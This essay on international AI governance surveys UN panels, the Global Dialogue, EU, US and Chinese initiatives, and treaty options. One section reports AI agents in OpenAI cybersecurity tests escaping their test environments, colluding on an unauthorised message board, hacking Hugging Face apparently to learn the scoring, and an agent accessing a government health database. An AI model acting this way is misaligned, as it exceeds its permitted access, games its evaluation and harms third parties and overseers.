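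The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly consists of the Assembly's former presidents and is less powerful than it sounds. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) likened it to Britain's House of Lords. The Council asked Glenn to chair an expert panel on AGI, whose members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue, all serving in a personal capacity. The panel published its report in May 2025, as Di Berardo (2025) announced in *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations*.

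They shared a central technoprogressive worry. Imagining the Digital Future's *Work must begin today on forging international agreements* quotes a warning that AGI in the hands of a few countries, companies or elite groups could create global monopolies over intelligence and innovation. They proposed an observatory to track progress towards AGI, an international certification system, a framework convention, and a feasibility study for a UN agency. In a framework convention, governments agree on general aims first and add detailed obligations later, so it is easier to sign but slow to take effect. Governments adopted the framework convention on climate change in 1992, and its first binding limits on emissions came into force in 2005.

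The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence*, which draws on the report, argues that shared fear of an uncontrolled nuclear arms race led to agreements, and that fear of an AGI race should lead to them too. But Washington and Moscow set up their hotline and agreed their first limits on nuclear testing only in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war. Both also already had nuclear weapons by then, whereas a government that fears a rival's AGI may still want to build its own.

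In 2025 the General Assembly chose something milder, creating an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The 40-member panel released its first report on 1 July 2026, after three months' work, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The report also warns that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Hughes gives the same reason for building the regulator early, but the chairs declined to recommend any policy because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

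The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) counts more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives lower figures. Attendance was high on either count, but governments said very little in their statements about where countries could stop AI from becoming a threat to peace. Governments also disagreed on basic values. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights, which the joint statement of China and the Group of 77 developing countries did not mention. According to EJIL: Talk!, universal access to AI is the theme most likely to produce commitments.

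The Dialogue's chairs ended their work in September with an 18-page summary. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the chairs of the next session, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas. The Dialogue currently has a mandate for only that one further meeting, while the panel has a three-year term.

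The UN route has been more successful at getting attention. In August 2025, Wood urged diplomats' advisers to put AGI on the agenda of the General Assembly's annual debate, because every country would then have to research the subject and state a position. A year later, speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Yet at the Security Council that same month, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that talks between countries about AI must not turn into "global governance". Further discussion cannot remove that obstacle unless the American government changes its mind.

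### Smaller coalitions and their powers

Wood was willing to start with simple agreements among a few countries. The Millennium Project also considered a middle course between a coalition and a universal process. According to Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session*, a letter to the Assembly's president asked for a "committee of the willing" to draft a UN convention, which might lead to an agency. A small group can write a text faster than 193 governments, but the agency would still need the countries that build the most powerful models to take part.

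The European Union is the coalition with the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. American and Chinese companies must also comply if they want to sell in Europe. But the EU has softened its AI law by delaying the obligations on high-risk uses by 16 months.

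The American approach is voluntary. In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order creating a framework under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful AI model before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

The United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. By the summer it had 24 signatories, including the Netherlands, home of the chip-machine maker ASML. Taiwan has endorsed its principles separately. These countries could probably make a holdout's chip supply very expensive, but they are cooperating to promote growth. As part of the initiative, the State Department is funding a system to certify and track shipments of chips and AI equipment, starting with a trial in Panama's ports. The system is meant to speed goods through customs, but its records would also show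 where the chips went, which could help inspectors.

China is building a separate organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries had signed the agreement to establish it by August 2026. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which developing countries that want access to AI may find more attractive than an inspectorate. Two rival blocs could each agree safety rules among their own members, but neither could verify what the other was doing.

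Hughes wanted agencies that could monitor dangerous work, verify that governments and companies kept their agreements, and trigger penalties. Here is how the bodies and programmes of 2026 compare with those requirements.

| | Monitoring | Verification | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Partial: reviews existing evidence | None | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | None | None | None |
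| UN Security Council | Occasional briefings on AI | None for AI | Available in principle, but five countries have a veto |
| European Commission | Yes, for general-purpose models on its market | Yes, by evaluating models | Fines and loss of market access |
| US federal framework | Up to 30 days' access, if the developer agrees | Voluntary | None for declining |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | None in its stated purpose | None in its stated purpose | None in its stated purpose |

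Only the European Commission meets all three requirements, and it does so only for companies, not states. It has no right to enter a laboratory in Shanghai or California, and Europe's AI law exempts military systems. A company that considered the rules too costly could also leave the European market and keep building AI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face and the response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". The evaluation organisation METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying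 mainly to learn how the test was scored.

This incident is close to the kind of event that advocates of regulation expect to change governments' minds, because the danger was real but the damage was small enough that everyone could still respond. In September the UN's scientific panel described the incident in a briefing paper. On 23 September, France used its presidency of the Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. But the meeting did not produce a new international body, and the United States and China took opposite positions.

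Existing authorities took the legal action. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models, after both disclosed that agents had escaped and hacked other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

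European law may have a serious gap. Some lawyers argue that its exemption for research puts this kind of testing beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, the world's strongest AI regulator could act after a company put a model on the market but not while the model was escaping from a test, which is one of the dangers Wood singled out.

National action worked reasonably well here because OpenAI is a Californian company with customers in Europe. If a Chinese military laboratory had lost control of the same agents, neither a Californian court nor a European fine would have been much use. National authorities also decide what to investigate, and other countries have no right to see their findings.

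The Chernobyl disaster shows that a warning can produce international law quickly. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing publicly until Sweden detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, governments meeting at the IAEA adopted a treaty that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. Fallout over much of Europe had given them a strong reason to cooperate, and the IAEA already had the staff and procedures to prepare a text. The treaty also imposed few obligations on them, because it gave inspectors no new powers.

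Five months after the break-in at Hugging Face, governments had no comparable treaty for AI. The nearest equivalent is what the Center on International Cooperation calls a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". Such a deal does not bind other countries, but it suggests even a government opposed to global governance can see some value in cooperating on accidents.

Waiting for a more frightening warning would be risky. In an invented example, each year brings a 20% chance of a serious warning and a 5% chance of a catastrophe, so a warning is four times as likely to come first. But if only one warning in four leads governments to create an effective authority, the catastrophe is as likely to come first as the authority. If half of the warnings led to one, the authority would be twice as likely to come first.

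Campaigners and willing governments could improve those odds by preparing before the next incident. They could draft a treaty on reporting AI accidents, choose an existing body to receive the reports, and agree in advance what kind of accident would start talks on inspection. The New York session in May 2027 would be a good place to present the draft. Developing countries could make access to computing power a condition of signing, and the United States could join without accepting a global regulator. The treaty would fall far short of what Hughes wanted, but it would give the next negotiators a staff and a record of past accidents, as the IAEA did in 1986.
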